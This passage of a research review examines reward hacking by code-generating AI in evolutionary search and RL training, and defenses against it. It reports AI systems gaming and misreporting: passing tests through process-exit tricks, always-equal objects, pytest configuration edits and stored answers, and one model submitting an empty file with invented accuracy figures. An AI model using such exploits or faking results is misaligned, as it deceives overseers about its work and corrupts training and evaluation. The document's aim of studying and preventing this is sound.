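*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports that the search exploited approximate checks. For example, a problem may require a function to be positive everywhere, but a computer can test only a finite number of points. The search can then find a function that is positive at every tested point and negative somewhere between them. The paper also reports that the search exploited unreliable answers from cheap language models used as judges.

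*Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) reminds mathematicians that AlphaEvolve optimises whatever the evaluator measures. According to *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), a search without a smooth score tends either to stall or to exploit loopholes. Users therefore give partial credit, so that the score rises as the search gets closer to a solution. But partial credit also rewards constructions that nobody wants. One mathematician in the study by Bäuerle and colleagues needed a construction that met a condition in every case, and noted that one meeting it in 99% of cases would be a very different object. The AlphaEvolve team suggested keeping the partial credit but adding a high penalty for each missed case.

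These reports don't establish how often exploits occur. Bäuerle and colleagues, who developed the interface at Google DeepMind, collected interviews and messages but did not publish a count. Collections of anecdotes have the same limit. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) chose the 26 first-hand accounts from across machine learning in *AI Finds A Way*, their sequel to the collection by Lehman and colleagues, for being surprising.

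The mathematicians mostly dealt with exploits by hand. They ran a short experiment, looked at pictures of the resulting constructions to see whether the progress was real, changed the evaluation function and started again. This depends on users who can recognise a false solution. It also takes time, since after they close one loophole, the search may find another that nobody had foreseen.

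## Training a model on execution rewards

In the program searches above, the language model stayed the same, so deleting an exploit from the archive ended its influence. Many developers train the model itself on test results, and an accepted exploit then makes the model more likely to write similar ones.

Developers train models on execution results in two main ways. In *filtered fine-tuning*, a model writes many programs, the evaluator discards those that fail, and the developer trains a model to imitate the rest. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the evaluator gives each program a reward, often 1 for passing and 0 for failing, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make rewarded programs more likely. Several experiments below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each task, the model writes a group of programs, and GRPO raises the probability of those that scored above the group's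 average and lowers the probability of those that scored below it.

With a fixed model and fixed tests, the false acceptance rate for a task is constant. Training can change it even if the tests stay the same, because the rate depends on which wrong programs the model writes.

### How an exploit spreads through training

Suppose a model either makes an honest attempt at a task, which passes with probability h, or uses an exploit, which passes with probability e. Let x be the share of its programs that use the exploit. The evaluator then accepts a share xe that are exploits and a share (1 − x)h that are honest. If training makes the model reproduce the mix of accepted programs, the new share of exploits is

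x′ = xe / (xe + (1 − x)h)

In terms of odds, this is

x′/(1 − x′) = (e/h) × x/(1 − x)

Each round therefore multiplies the odds of the exploit by e/h. Suppose the exploit starts at 1% and always passes (e = 1), while honest attempts pass half the time (h = 0.5) and only when they are correct. The odds start at 1:99 and double every round:

| Rounds of training | Exploits | Programs that pass | Correct programs | False acceptance rate |
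|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 50.5% | 49.5% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 7.5% | 53.7% | 46.3% | 13.9% |
| 5 | 24.4% | 62.2% | 37.8% | 39.3% |
| 7 | 56.4% | 78.2% | 21.8% | 72.1% |
| 10 | 91.2% | 95.6% | 4.4% | 95.4% |

After three rounds, the pass rate has risen by about three points, which is easy to mistake for modest progress. The exploit's share passes 50% in the seventh round. The false acceptance rate rises from 2% to 95%, although the tests have not changed.

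The result depends on several assumptions:

- The model must write the exploit at least once. If x is zero, multiplying the odds leaves it at zero. A rare exploit may also never appear. If one program in 100,000 uses it and each round has 10,000 programs, there is a 90% chance that the first round contains none.
- Honest attempts do not improve. If training instead raised h by 0.1 each round until it reached 1, the exploit would level off at about 6%, because it would no longer have an advantage.
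- The exploit works on every task, so the model can reuse it.
- Each round reproduces the accepted mix exactly. An RL step usually changes a model much less than this, and some developers add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so seven rounds here do not correspond to seven RL steps.

In this model, exploits spread fastest on hard tasks. If honest attempts pass only 1% of the time, the odds of an exploit relative to an honest attempt rise a hundredfold per round, so an exploit that starts at 1% of attempts reaches about 50% after one round.

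### Training with an evaluator that programs can manipulate

The single-agent experiments in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* come close to that extreme case. The researchers trained four open-weight models (anyone can download the weights) with 7 to 14 billion parameters for 500 GRPO steps on 1,461 hard problems from CodeContests.

The reward came mainly from a leaky evaluator, which ran the tests with pytest in the same folder as the model's files. A program could pass without solving the problem by ending the process with a success code before any test failed, by returning an object that Python treats as equal to anything, or by adding a configuration file that makes pytest report failures as passes. A strict evaluator blocked all three exploits by calling the program's function in a separate process and comparing its output as text. The researchers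 used the strict evaluator only to measure the results. They counted a program as a reward hack if it contained one of these exploits, passed the leaky evaluator and failed the strict one, regardless of the model's intent.

In one set of runs, the system prompt described the exploits, in five versions that ranged from asking the model to use them to forbidding their use. With every version, the pass rate rose on the leaky evaluator but stayed near zero on the strict one, and almost all the passing programs were reward hacks. Forbidding the exploits delayed them and made them somewhat less common but did not prevent them.

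Describing an exploit in the prompt almost guarantees that the model will try it, so the researchers ran a second set of experiments with prompts that did not mention exploits. Before RL, they trained each model on about 47,000 synthetic documents that described the exploits and condemned them as misaligned behaviour, then on ordinary instruction data. All four models still learned to exploit the evaluator during RL.

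Two of the models also had versions trained with only the documents or only RL, and these rarely passed even the leaky evaluator. In this experiment, exploits became common only when a model was both trained on documents describing them and rewarded for using them. This fits the assumption that training on rewards can amplify only what the model already writes.

The choice of problems probably made the effect much stronger. Honest attempts by these models almost never passed, so h was close to zero and an exploit was nearly the only way to earn the test reward. The experiment also doesn't show that a strict reward would have produced models that program better, because a model that almost never solves a problem would have received very little reward to learn from. The strict evaluator also missed some exploits. In the second set of runs, the two Qwen models sometimes passed it, mainly by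 storing the answers to the tests.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler environment in which the true reward is easy to compute. The model must combine a few given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target, using each number exactly once. It can edit both its answer file and the test file. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes, and the true reward is 1 if the arithmetic is right. *Countdown-Code* counts a run as reward hacking if the proxy reward is 1 and the true reward is 0, again regardless of intent.

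*Right in the Right Way* (2026) uses this environment to compare training methods. Models trained with RL on the proxy reward alone quickly learned to exploit the test. The paper's own method adds a reward for resembling demonstrations. Models trained this way came close to the accuracy of RL on the true reward with very little hacking, even though 10% of the demonstrations showed cheating. A second source of reward can therefore counteract a faulty test, though the paper does not claim that it always will, and the method depends on having demonstrations that mostly contain the desired behaviour.

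### Models with different kinds of post-training

Researchers seldom have access to the training of the most capable models, so they compare finished ones. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step jobs such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up code. Each job had an honest solution but offered shortcuts, such as a metadata file that contained the answers. The benchmark counts a run as an exploit if the logs show one of six kinds of shortcut, even if the output is right.

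The closest comparison is between two DeepSeek models that share an architecture and *pretraining* (the initial training on large amounts of text) but differ in *post-training* (all later training). DeepSeek-V3, whose post-training focused on imitating examples, used exploits in 0.6% of evaluations (95% interval 0.1% to 2.6%). DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to RL, used them in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%). The gap was between 11 and 16 percentage points in each of the four task families.

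In one run, R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a classifier. It read the script that would check its submission, found that the script did not load the classifier, and submitted an empty file with invented accuracy figures.

Thaman calls the comparison observational because all of post-training differs between the two models. The benchmark also did not include the shared pretrained model, so the gap could mean that RL made exploits more common, that imitation training made them rarer, or both. OpenAI's models show the same pattern, with exploit rates of 0.9% for GPT-4o and 11.8% for o3, which relies heavily on RL. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, whose training Thaman says also included RL, used no exploits on the standard tasks, so RL alone doesn't determine how often a model cheats.

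The benchmark also has harder versions of its tasks, which take more work to solve legitimately but offer the same shortcuts. All 13 models used more exploits on these. R1-Zero's exploit rate rose from 13.9% to 22.3%, and Sonnet 4.5's rose from zero to 1.8%, although an increase that small in a single model could be chance. The pattern is consistent with the ratio e/h, since harder tasks lower h and leave e unchanged. But these models were already trained, so the increase reflects how they choose between strategies, not further learning.

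### Wrong programs in training environments and data

These experiments use evaluators with known gaps, so they don't show how many gaps real training environments contain. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had a language model attack 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified by writing patches meant to pass the tests without solving the issue. Rajan ran the patches that the model rated at least 7 out of 10 for confidence, then compared the passing ones with the project's own fix on additional inputs. A task counted as hackable if at least one passing patch behaved differently from that fix.

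Claude Sonnet 4 found such a patch for 11 tasks (22.4%). The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 found one for an average of 57.8% of tasks over three runs. The rate therefore depends on the attacking model as well as the tests.

The first version of the audit, from June 2026, gave 28.6% for Sonnet 4. It counted every task with a passing patch as hackable, but for three of those 14 tasks, all the passing patches were the correct fix. The revised figures still have weaknesses. The tasks come from only two of the benchmark's 12 projects, and the attacker was given up to 30 lines of the reference fix, which a model in training would not have. Without those lines, Sonnet 5.5's rate was 32.0%. A patch that differs from the reference may also be a valid alternative. When only differences on inputs described in the issue are counted, the rates are 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5.

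These rates don't measure how often a model would write an exploit without being asked. Rajan therefore also examined patches that had already passed tests and gone into training data. SWE-smith, a dataset of coding tasks, comes with 5,016 records of agents' work. Its developers kept each record because the final patch passed the tests, then used the records to fine-tune a model called SWE-agent-LM-32B.

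Rajan checked 873 of these patches, one per task, leaving out those identical to the reference fix. Of these, 530 behaved differently from the reference on at least one input, and 169 did so on an input that the issue described. A language model judged 60 of the 169 wrong, or 6.9% of the 873. The estimate is 6.4% if a second model also has to judge the patch wrong, and 10.5% if either model's verdict is enough. No person labelled any of the cases. Similar checks judged 26 of 485 patches wrong (5.4%) in the training data of R2E-Gym, a collection of coding environments, and 9 of 384 (2.3%) in Open-SWE-Traces, a dataset from Nvidia.

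The wrong patches differ in what a model might learn from them. One detected the random seeds used by the tests and returned answers from a stored table, a trick that would also work on other tasks. Another made a login service skip its security checks. A fix that misses one case in one library is an ordinary mistake, and copying it probably teaches a model little about passing other tests. The share of wrong examples therefore doesn't fully measure the harm they do, and Rajan doesn't claim to show how they affect training.

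Audits have also found weaknesses other than poor test coverage. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model across 147 environments and looked for reward hacks in them. They list leaked reference answers, solutions an agent could recover from elsewhere in the environment, lookup tables, and scores a constant answer could earn. More test cases would help against some lookup tables but not against an answer key that the agent can read.

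### A controlled comparison that found little harm

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured what such errors do to a model by comparing training on weak tests with training on better ones under otherwise identical conditions. Zhang preregistered the main analysis and trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct for 400 GRPO steps on 250 MBPP problems. In one arm, a program earned its reward by passing the original tests, about three per problem. In the other, it had to pass the extra tests from MBPP+, about 105 per problem. Each arm had five runs with different random seeds.

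Zhang then measured both arms on 292 held-out problems from MBPP and HumanEval+, using the extra tests. The arm with the better tests finished 0.20 percentage points ahead (90% interval −0.42 to 0.74). The upper bound on the loss from using weak tests was 0.75 points, within the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set beforehand as acceptable. The arm with weak tests had collected 8.37 points more reward during training. Its higher reward was therefore a poor guide to its ability, but the weak tests did that ability little measurable harm. The average loss also stayed within the margin when Zhang repeated the experiment with two other small models.

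The comparison may have been slightly unfair to the weak tests, because the held-out tests were the same kind as those used to reward the other arm.

The reweighting model can account for the result if we treat individual programs as the behaviours. Suppose that, for some task, the model being trained sometimes writes a correct program and sometimes a wrong one, and that both always pass the tests. Then e/h is 1. Training makes both programs more common and failing programs less common, but does not favour the correct program over the wrong one.

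The training records fit this account. In the arm with weak tests, programs that failed the extra tests made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. The untrained models already produced most of the same wrong outputs. Zhang examined 11 recurring errors, and nine of them were at least as common before training as after it, as a share of the programs that passed the weak tests but failed the extra ones. Extending training to 800 steps did not make the errors more common.

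An exploit that ends the test process works on almost any task, so each reward for it makes the model more likely to use it on every task. But a program that passes the tests despite mishandling an unusual input earns a reward only on that one problem. This difference may explain why the two experiments had such different results, although they also differed in model size and task difficulty.

Zhang's data do show a way weak tests could do harm. In 11.9% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program failed the extra tests, so the update favoured only programs that those tests would have rejected. On the 47 held-out problems with known weaknesses in their tests, the arm with weak tests finished 1.60 points behind. However, that result is exploratory, five problems account for 60% of the gap, and it did not clearly recur in the other two models.

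The extra tests also had errors. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed them in the main experiment and could confirm only 47.6% as wrong. Many of the others failed because the extra tests rejected correct code, used inputs that the problem did not allow, or hit a time limit. These errors may have reduced the advantage of the arm with better tests.

This finding does not establish that weak tests are harmless in general. Training improved either arm by only about two points across the held-out problems, so a loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of the gain. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, the problems were short, and the programs contained no deliberate exploits. Zhang also cites arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues (2026) in which deliberately planted, systematic false acceptances caused outcomes ranging from a lower plateau to complete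 collapse. The damage depended on the pattern of the errors, not their overall rate. Random errors are less of a concern because they average out over many attempts. Another study that Zhang cites found little loss when up to 15% of verdicts were flipped at random.

### When stricter filtering makes a model worse

If false acceptances do limited harm, rejecting every doubtful program could hurt training more than it helps. Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues studied this trade-off in filtered fine-tuning in *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025). They had a language model write programming problems, solutions and tests, and kept the solutions that passed the tests. They then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 70,000 of these solutions plus a fixed set of other data, and measured how often its first attempt was correct on six coding benchmarks.

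Requiring solutions to pass two tests instead of one improved the trained model by about three points, but requiring three or four made it worse than requiring two. Every training set was the same size, so a shortage of examples cannot explain the decline. The mix of problems did change, because stricter filtering removed more of the hard ones.

Faulty tests could produce this effect even if they are only slightly worse on hard problems. Suppose each generated test wrongly rejects 5% of correct solutions to easy problems and 20% of correct solutions to hard ones, independently of the other tests. After four tests, 81% of the correct easy solutions remain but only 41% of the hard ones. If the two groups were the same size at the start, solutions to hard problems would make up about a third of those remaining.

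Losing hard problems from the training set can lower a model's score. In a separate comparison, Gureja and colleagues kept the share of medium problems at 40% and varied the shares of hard and easy ones. A model trained on 40% hard and 20% easy problems scored six points higher than one trained on 20% hard and 40% easy. In this comparison, a solution had to pass only 60% of its tests.

Accepting solutions that passed at least 70% of the tests, rather than all of them, also improved the model in the main experiments, but only when the tests were thorough, targeting edge cases and neglected parts of the code. When the tests were simple, the lower pass mark made the model worse. One likely reason is that a solution that fails one of several demanding tests may be nearly right, or the test may be wrong, whereas a solution that fails an easy test probably has a serious fault.

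Correctness still had some effect, since on the same problems a model trained on solutions that passed their tests scored three points higher than one trained on solutions that failed. Developers should judge a filter by the model it produces, because a filter with higher acceptance precision can leave a worse training set. These results apply to imitation of a larger model's solutions. In RL, where a model learns from its own programs over many steps, a lenient pass mark could give an exploit more time to spread.

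### How cheating distorts the measurement of a trained model

Once a model often exploits its tests, it becomes hard to say how capable it is. In June 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run with the same agent program. METR was trying to estimate the model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that a model completes half the time. The trade publication R&D World reported three estimates, which differ only in how they score the runs with cheating:

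| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400 hours) |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours |

In a run where the model cheated, nobody knows whether it could have solved the task honestly. Counting these runs as failures assumes it never could, and counting them as successes assumes it always could. If METR detected every case, the model's ability without cheating should lie between the first and last estimates, but those two estimates differ by a factor of more than 20. Any undetected cheating would have counted as success and made all three estimates too high.

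Discarding the runs is a fair compromise only if cheating is unrelated to task difficulty. In Thaman's benchmark, models cheated more on harder tasks. According to Transformer's news report *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, discarding the runs also removed data from some of METR's most informative tasks. That loss of data helps explain why the interval is so wide.

METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. METR also could not determine from the evaluation why the model cheats, because it had no version of the model trained on different rewards.

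## Making the signal harder to satisfy wrongly

Once a model has learned to cheat, its scores are hard to interpret, so developers try to make the evaluator accept fewer wrong programs in the first place. Stopping a search early limits the number of wrong submissions, and rescoring the winner removes some of the luck from its score, but neither changes which programs the evaluator accepts.

### More tests

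The obvious remedy for weak coverage is to add tests, which Zhao and colleagues tried in *SpecBench*. One variation added visible tests that combined several features, as the held-out tests do. Another added combination tests about as hard as the held-out ones. The held-out tests stayed the same throughout.

Combination tests cut the gap between visible and held-out pass rates from 35 points to 9 for the SQL database. But the gap grew by 25 points for the C compiler and barely changed for several other tasks.

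The SQL result is weaker than it looks because the task has only 11 held-out tests, so 26 points is about three tests. Harder visible tests can also shrink the gap without improving the program. Suppose a program passes every single-feature test and 65% of the combination tests, a gap of 35 points. If combination tests then make up half of the visible set, the visible pass rate falls to 82.5% and the gap halves. The held-out pass rate is a better guide than the gap to whether added tests helped.

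This effect can't explain why the compiler's gap grew. Zhao and colleagues think the larger set of tests imposed conflicting requirements on code whose parts depend closely on one another. Where the gap barely moved, they suspect the combinations were too hard for the agents. A generator may be unable to write a correct program even when the tests specify what it should do. GenProg, for example, still found no correct repairs after researchers strengthened its tests.

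Added tests also achieve little if they resemble the existing ones. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, give an approximate formula for this. Let p be the average probability that one test exposes a wrong program, and ρ the average correlation between tests. Then n tests are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ, so the detection rate levels off at about 1 − (1 − p)^(1/ρ). With p = 0.2 and ρ = 0.1, the formula gives a detection rate of 69% for 10 tests, 85% for 50 and 89% for 500, and the limit is also about 89%. In experiments with randomly generated inputs, detection did level off below 100%.

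The formula describes an average over many wrong programs. For any one of them, enough independent random inputs will expose any fault that the input generator can trigger. Detection levels off because some programs fail only on inputs that the generator almost never produces, such as a very long list or a number at the edge of the permitted range. Changing how inputs are chosen will catch more of these programs than adding more inputs of the same kind.

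Every extra test takes time to write and to run on each variant, and it may itself be wrong. If each test wrongly rejects 1% of correct programs, independently of the others, 100 tests together reject 63% of them. Some of the tests generated in SWE-ABS could reject correct programs because they required behaviour not mentioned in the issue.

### Choosing by pass count on generated tests

Language models can write tests cheaply, but many of those tests are wrong. A selection rule that tolerates some wrong tests is to have a model write N programs and a pool of K tests, run every program on every test, and keep the program that passes the most. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, prove when this rule becomes reliable. They use two rates for a given problem:

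- α is the probability that a test expects the wrong output, so that a trusted correct program fails it.
- δ is the probability that a test expects the right output and a wrong program fails it. If there are several wrong programs, δ refers to the one that is hardest to catch.

The proof follows the lead of a correct program over a wrong one:

1. Each test changes the lead by +1, 0 or −1. It adds 1 with probability at least δ, and subtracts 1 with probability at most α, because only a wrong test can favour the wrong program.
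2. After K tests, the expected lead is therefore at least K(δ − α).
3. If δ > α and the tests are independent, Hoeffding's inequality (a standard bound on sums of independent, limited quantities) says that the lead is zero or negative with probability at most exp(−K(δ − α)²/2).
4. At most N − 1 of the programs are wrong, so the rule picks a wrong program with probability at most (N − 1) × exp(−K(δ − α)²/2).

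The risk falls exponentially with the number of tests if at least one of the N programs is correct. With 16 programs, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.4, the bound falls to 5% at 127 tests. The main experiments used one test per program, so each problem had 16 or 32 tests. With 16 programs and 16 tests, the bound is below 1 only if δ exceeds α by more than 0.58. The theorem therefore explains why more tests should help, but not the size of the measured gains.

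Xu and colleagues trained models to write both programs and tests. At first, a test earned a reward if a trusted solution passed it. Once about 75% of tests met this standard, a test also had to make a particular wrong program fail. After training, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 37.0% of LiveCodeBench problems on its first attempt. Using its own tests to choose among 32 attempts raised this to 48.8%, and using four tests per program instead of one raised it to 50.5%.

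The quality of the tests mattered more than their number. Before training, the same model's own tests raised its success rate from 28.6% to 43.0%. The public tests that come with each problem, fewer than three on average, raised it to 46.0% by themselves, and using both gave 46.2%. On TACO, another set of programming problems, an untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model gained almost nothing from its own tests (5.6% to 5.8%).

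Training took 960 hours on H100 processors for the larger model and required a trusted solution to every training problem. After training, writing a test used about a third as many tokens as writing a program.

It is also better to give programs credit for passing part of a test suite, because many generated tests are wrong and a single wrong test can make a correct program fail the whole suite. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026), Menet, Hersche and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B write ten programs and ten test suites for each of 143 quantum programming tasks. A randomly chosen program was correct 42.0% of the time. Choosing the program that passed the most complete suites raised this to 48.5%, and choosing by the share of individual tests passed raised it to 54.1%.

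### When one model writes both the code and the tests

The proof by Xu and colleagues assumes that the tests are independent once the programs are fixed. They acknowledge that shared prompts or randomness can make tests dependent, in which case K tests provide less evidence than K independent ones. A shared misunderstanding is a worse problem because it can make the rule fail even if the tests are independent.

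Suppose a problem asks for the second-largest distinct value in a list, so that [5, 5, 3] should give 3. A model usually misreads this as the second entry after sorting from high to low, which gives 5. If all the model's tests use lists like this one, and 70% of them expect the misread answer, then a program with the same misreading passes 70% of the tests (α = 0.7) and a correct program passes 30% (δ = 0.3). By the same inequality, the correct program has less than a 0.04% chance of passing at least as many of 100 tests as the wrong one, so adding tests makes it almost certain that the wrong program is chosen.

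The condition has to hold for each problem separately, and an average over many problems can hide the ones where it fails. Suppose the model understands 80% of problems, with α = 0.1 and δ = 0.5, and misreads the rest, with α = 0.7 and δ = 0.3. The averages, 0.22 and 0.46, seem to satisfy the condition, but the rule still fails on the 20% of problems the model misreads, however many tests it writes.

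When language models write code before tests, their tests can catch fewer faults. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected wrong programs from five language models on three sets of Python problems. They left out programs that crashed or failed more than half of the reference tests, and kept the hardest to catch for each problem. The same models then wrote tests. Tests written from the task description alone exposed about 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests written in the same conversation as the faulty code.

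Giving the model the description as well as the code barely helped, which suggests that a model relies mainly on the code once it has seen it. Asking the model to summarise the code, reason step by step or check its own tests did not solve the problem either. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests with self-checking and 4,374 from the description alone, but the larger set exposed fewer faults. Code coverage did not explain the difference.

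A more likely explanation is that the tests' expected outputs were wrong. Konstantinou and colleagues separately recorded whether a test used an input on which the faulty program and the reference behaved differently. Tests written from the description often used such inputs less frequently than the other tests did, but exposed more faults. The other tests triggered the faults, but had the faulty outputs as their expected results.

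Writing the tests first, or in a new conversation, is therefore an easy improvement. It still left about three quarters of these hard faults undetected, and the study did not measure how often the tests would have rejected correct programs. Tests from a separate model are not necessarily better either. When Xu and colleagues used tests from CodeRM-8B, a model trained to write unit tests, to choose among their 7-billion-parameter model's TACO programs, success fell slightly, from 24.1% to 23.7%.

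### What feedback from running code cannot settle

If the task description is ambiguous, even a model that tests its programs thoroughly may build the wrong thing. Menet and colleagues put this into a theorem about loops in which a model writes a program and tests, runs them, and tries again with the results. They split the reward for a program into an observable part (whether code and tests agree when run) and a hidden part (whether both match what the user wanted). *Regret* is the amount by which the loop's reward falls short of the best possible one. Over T rounds, they bound the expected total regret by

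β√(TΓ) + TΔ

Here Γ measures how much the model has to learn about the observable part, and β depends on the number of possible answers. When both terms are divided by T, the first shrinks towards zero as the rounds continue, but the second stays at Δ, which the paper calls the *irreducible regret*. The theorem assumes that the model picks each answer with the probability that it is the best one given the evidence so far. The paper has only indirect evidence that language models behave this way.

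To estimate Δ, they compared ten rounds of feedback from the benchmark's tests with ten rounds from tests the model had written. A Qwen3 model's success rate was 30.7 points lower with its own tests than with the benchmark's on difficult BigCodeBench tasks, 16.1 points lower on the quantum tasks, and about the same on LeetCode puzzles. The LeetCode descriptions usually include example inputs and outputs, which leave less room for misreading. On SWE-bench Verified, the gap was 5.3 points for an agent using another model.

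Ambiguity probably explains only part of these gaps. GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax-M2.1 worked from the same descriptions but improved very little with their own tests, so the gap also depends on how well a model writes tests. When the benchmark's tests provided the feedback, they also graded the result, so some of the programs they accepted may have been wrong.

A clearer task description can reduce ambiguity. When Menet and colleagues added a description of the hidden grading tests, with examples, to the quantum tasks, the gain from ten rounds of self-testing rose from 3.2 points to 7.1. Part of that increase may have come from telling the model what the hidden tests contained.

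They also suggest asking the user for clarification when the programs from the last few rounds behave differently from one another. Measuring this disagreement gave estimates of 27.1 and 11.7 points for the first two sets of tasks, fairly close to the gaps above. But it can't detect a misreading that the model makes every time, because the programs then all agree.

### Blind spots for human errors

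Tests written by a model may catch the mistakes that models make but miss others. Ma and colleagues collected 1,840 recent competition problems with an average of about 37 wrong human submissions each. They found that test suites built mainly from model output missed wrong human programs much more often than wrong model-written ones. The models' errors were similar to one another, while the human errors varied widely. The human errors may also be subtler, since competitors have usually tried to make their programs work before submitting them.

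When models directly wrote 50 complete tests per problem, the suites often caught fewer than 60% of the wrong submissions. They caught every known wrong submission for fewer than 10% of problems. The models' own programs passed these tests easily.

This matters less for a loop that contains only model-written programs, but incorrect ones also pass the tests. Ma and colleagues took model-written solutions that had passed LiveCodeBench's tests and submitted them to LeetCode's online judge. The judge rejected 20% of the solutions to medium problems and 40% of those to hard problems.

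Their remedy, SAGA, gives the model correct and incorrect human solutions and has it write code that generates inputs meant to expose errors. A trusted program supplies the expected outputs, so most of them are right. SAGA's tests caught 90.6% of wrong submissions, but they caught every wrong submission for only 32.6% of problems. If misses were spread evenly and independently, the second figure would be about 3%, so the misses must be concentrated in certain problems. The method also needs human attempts, which a new task usually lacks.

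### Tests that evolve with the programs

A fixed test suite becomes less informative as programs learn to pass it. Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *EvolveCoder*, therefore kept adding tests aimed at the programs that still passed. For each problem, eight language models wrote eight programs each. Each round then went as follows:

1. The system ran all 64 programs on the current tests.
2. A language model saw two of the best programs and three that disagreed with one another, and wrote tests for cases that the suite had missed.
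3. The model also saw five programs that behaved almost identically, and wrote tests that at least one would pass and at least one would fail.
4. The system dropped tests that fewer than 10% of the programs passed, because these were probably wrong, and removed most tests that gave the same pattern of results.

After three rounds, the share of programs that passed all their tests had fallen from 43.8% to 31.2%. Ruan and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B, with reinforcement learning on the problems and tests from each round. Before this training, the model averaged 44.8 on a set of coding benchmarks.

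| Round | Problems | Tests per problem | Average score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18,803 | 10.8 | 46.6 |
| 1 | 20,867 | 20.9 | 47.2 |
| 2 | 21,412 | 28.4 | 48.5 |
| 3 | 21,642 | 35.0 | 49.0 |

Training on the original tests produced 1.8 points of the 4.2-point gain, and the later rounds produced the other 2.4. The steady rise suggests that the new tests helped, but the later rounds also contained more problems, and the published scores have no margins of error. In Zhang's controlled comparison, which used small models and short problems, better tests made almost no difference to the trained model.

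As Ruan and colleagues point out, a lower pass rate doesn't prove that the tests improved. Wrong tests would lower it too. The researchers' filter can also favour a common mistake. Suppose 59 of the 64 programs are based on the same misreading of a problem and five are correct. The filter drops a correct test that exposes the misreading, because its pass rate is only 8%, but keeps a wrong test based on that misreading, which has a pass rate of 92%. Training on that suite would reward programs that make the mistake.

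The system's underlying weakness is that it judges a test by how the programs do on it. Xu and colleagues avoided this during training by checking every test against a trusted solution. Without such a solution, agreement between evolving programs and tests is weak evidence that either is correct. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that their filters can't guarantee correct tests.

### Held-out tests

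Tests withheld from the loop can expose programs that fit only the visible tests. They are also useful for choosing between finished programs. In *SpecBench*, the real compiler would have beaten the table of stored answers in a final comparison on held-out tests. However, these tests can't guide the search, and they lose their value if the developer uses them too often.

A random split of one test collection is not enough if the whole collection omits a requirement. Zhao and colleagues found that Claude's C compiler accepted a call with three arguments to a function that takes two, and a `break` statement outside any loop. Withholding half of the programs used to develop the compiler would not have revealed these errors, because every program was valid C. Held-out tests need to cover requirements that the visible tests omit, so someone has to write them from the specification.

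*Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives similar advice based on ten case studies of evolutionary search on computer systems problems. It recommends robust verification and diverse test sets, and argues that correctness is usually easy to check in this field. For example, an evaluator can confirm that a load balancer has scheduled every task. But developers have to include that check, and the evaluator in the transaction-scheduling task lacked it.

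### Restricting what a variant can change

Developers can also prevent variants from accessing the tests and scoring code. This addresses evaluator exploits but not weak tests or noise. The evidence is indirect. In the GRPO experiments, the strict evaluator's separate process blocked the known exploits but not stored answers.

A restriction is useful only if the system enforces it. In the cache search, OpenEvolve had markers for protected code but did not enforce them. Even when a restriction is enforced, a program can still exploit the evaluator through its output, as AlphaEvolve's list with a false length showed.

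Cheng and colleagues note that searches on systems problems often edit only a small piece of code, such as the core of a scheduler, which makes the result easier for people to read and check. They make this argument as practitioners and do not compare restricted searches with unrestricted ones. A tight restriction also rules out improvements that need changes elsewhere in the code.

### Inspecting candidates before they become parents

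Inspecting programs only at the end of a search may be too late, because an exploit may already have displaced the good ones, as in the cache search. If the loop inspects each high-scoring variant before using it as a parent, any exploit it catches leaves no descendants.

Some systems already have a gate of this kind. According to Cheng and colleagues, ShinkaEvolve builds new programs only from correct ones, while OpenEvolve has no such check. Across ten tasks, each run with two language models, OpenEvolve had the best result in nine cases and ShinkaEvolve in eight. These results don't show whether the gate helps, because the systems differ in many other ways and the scores came from the same kind of evaluator that a gate is meant to protect.

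Zhao and colleagues tested a weaker measure, reviews of the search history. A review after every apparent improvement raised the rate of reward hacking on algorithm problems but lowered it to 59.1% on graphics processor tasks. The reviews only added a warning to later prompts. They did not change any score or remove any program, so an exploit could still become a parent. The mixed results are therefore weak evidence about a gate that rejects programs.

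A gate stops only the exploits its inspector detects. Zhao and colleagues cite one study in which GPT-5.2 detected only 63% of reward hacks, and another in which language models detected them better than held-out tests did. Suppose a search of 8,000 variants produces eight exploits by chance, and an inspector catches each with a probability of 63%, independently. The probability that at least one gets through is 97.5%, and one may be enough to take over the search. A gate can still delay that takeover and reduce the number of exploits that spread.

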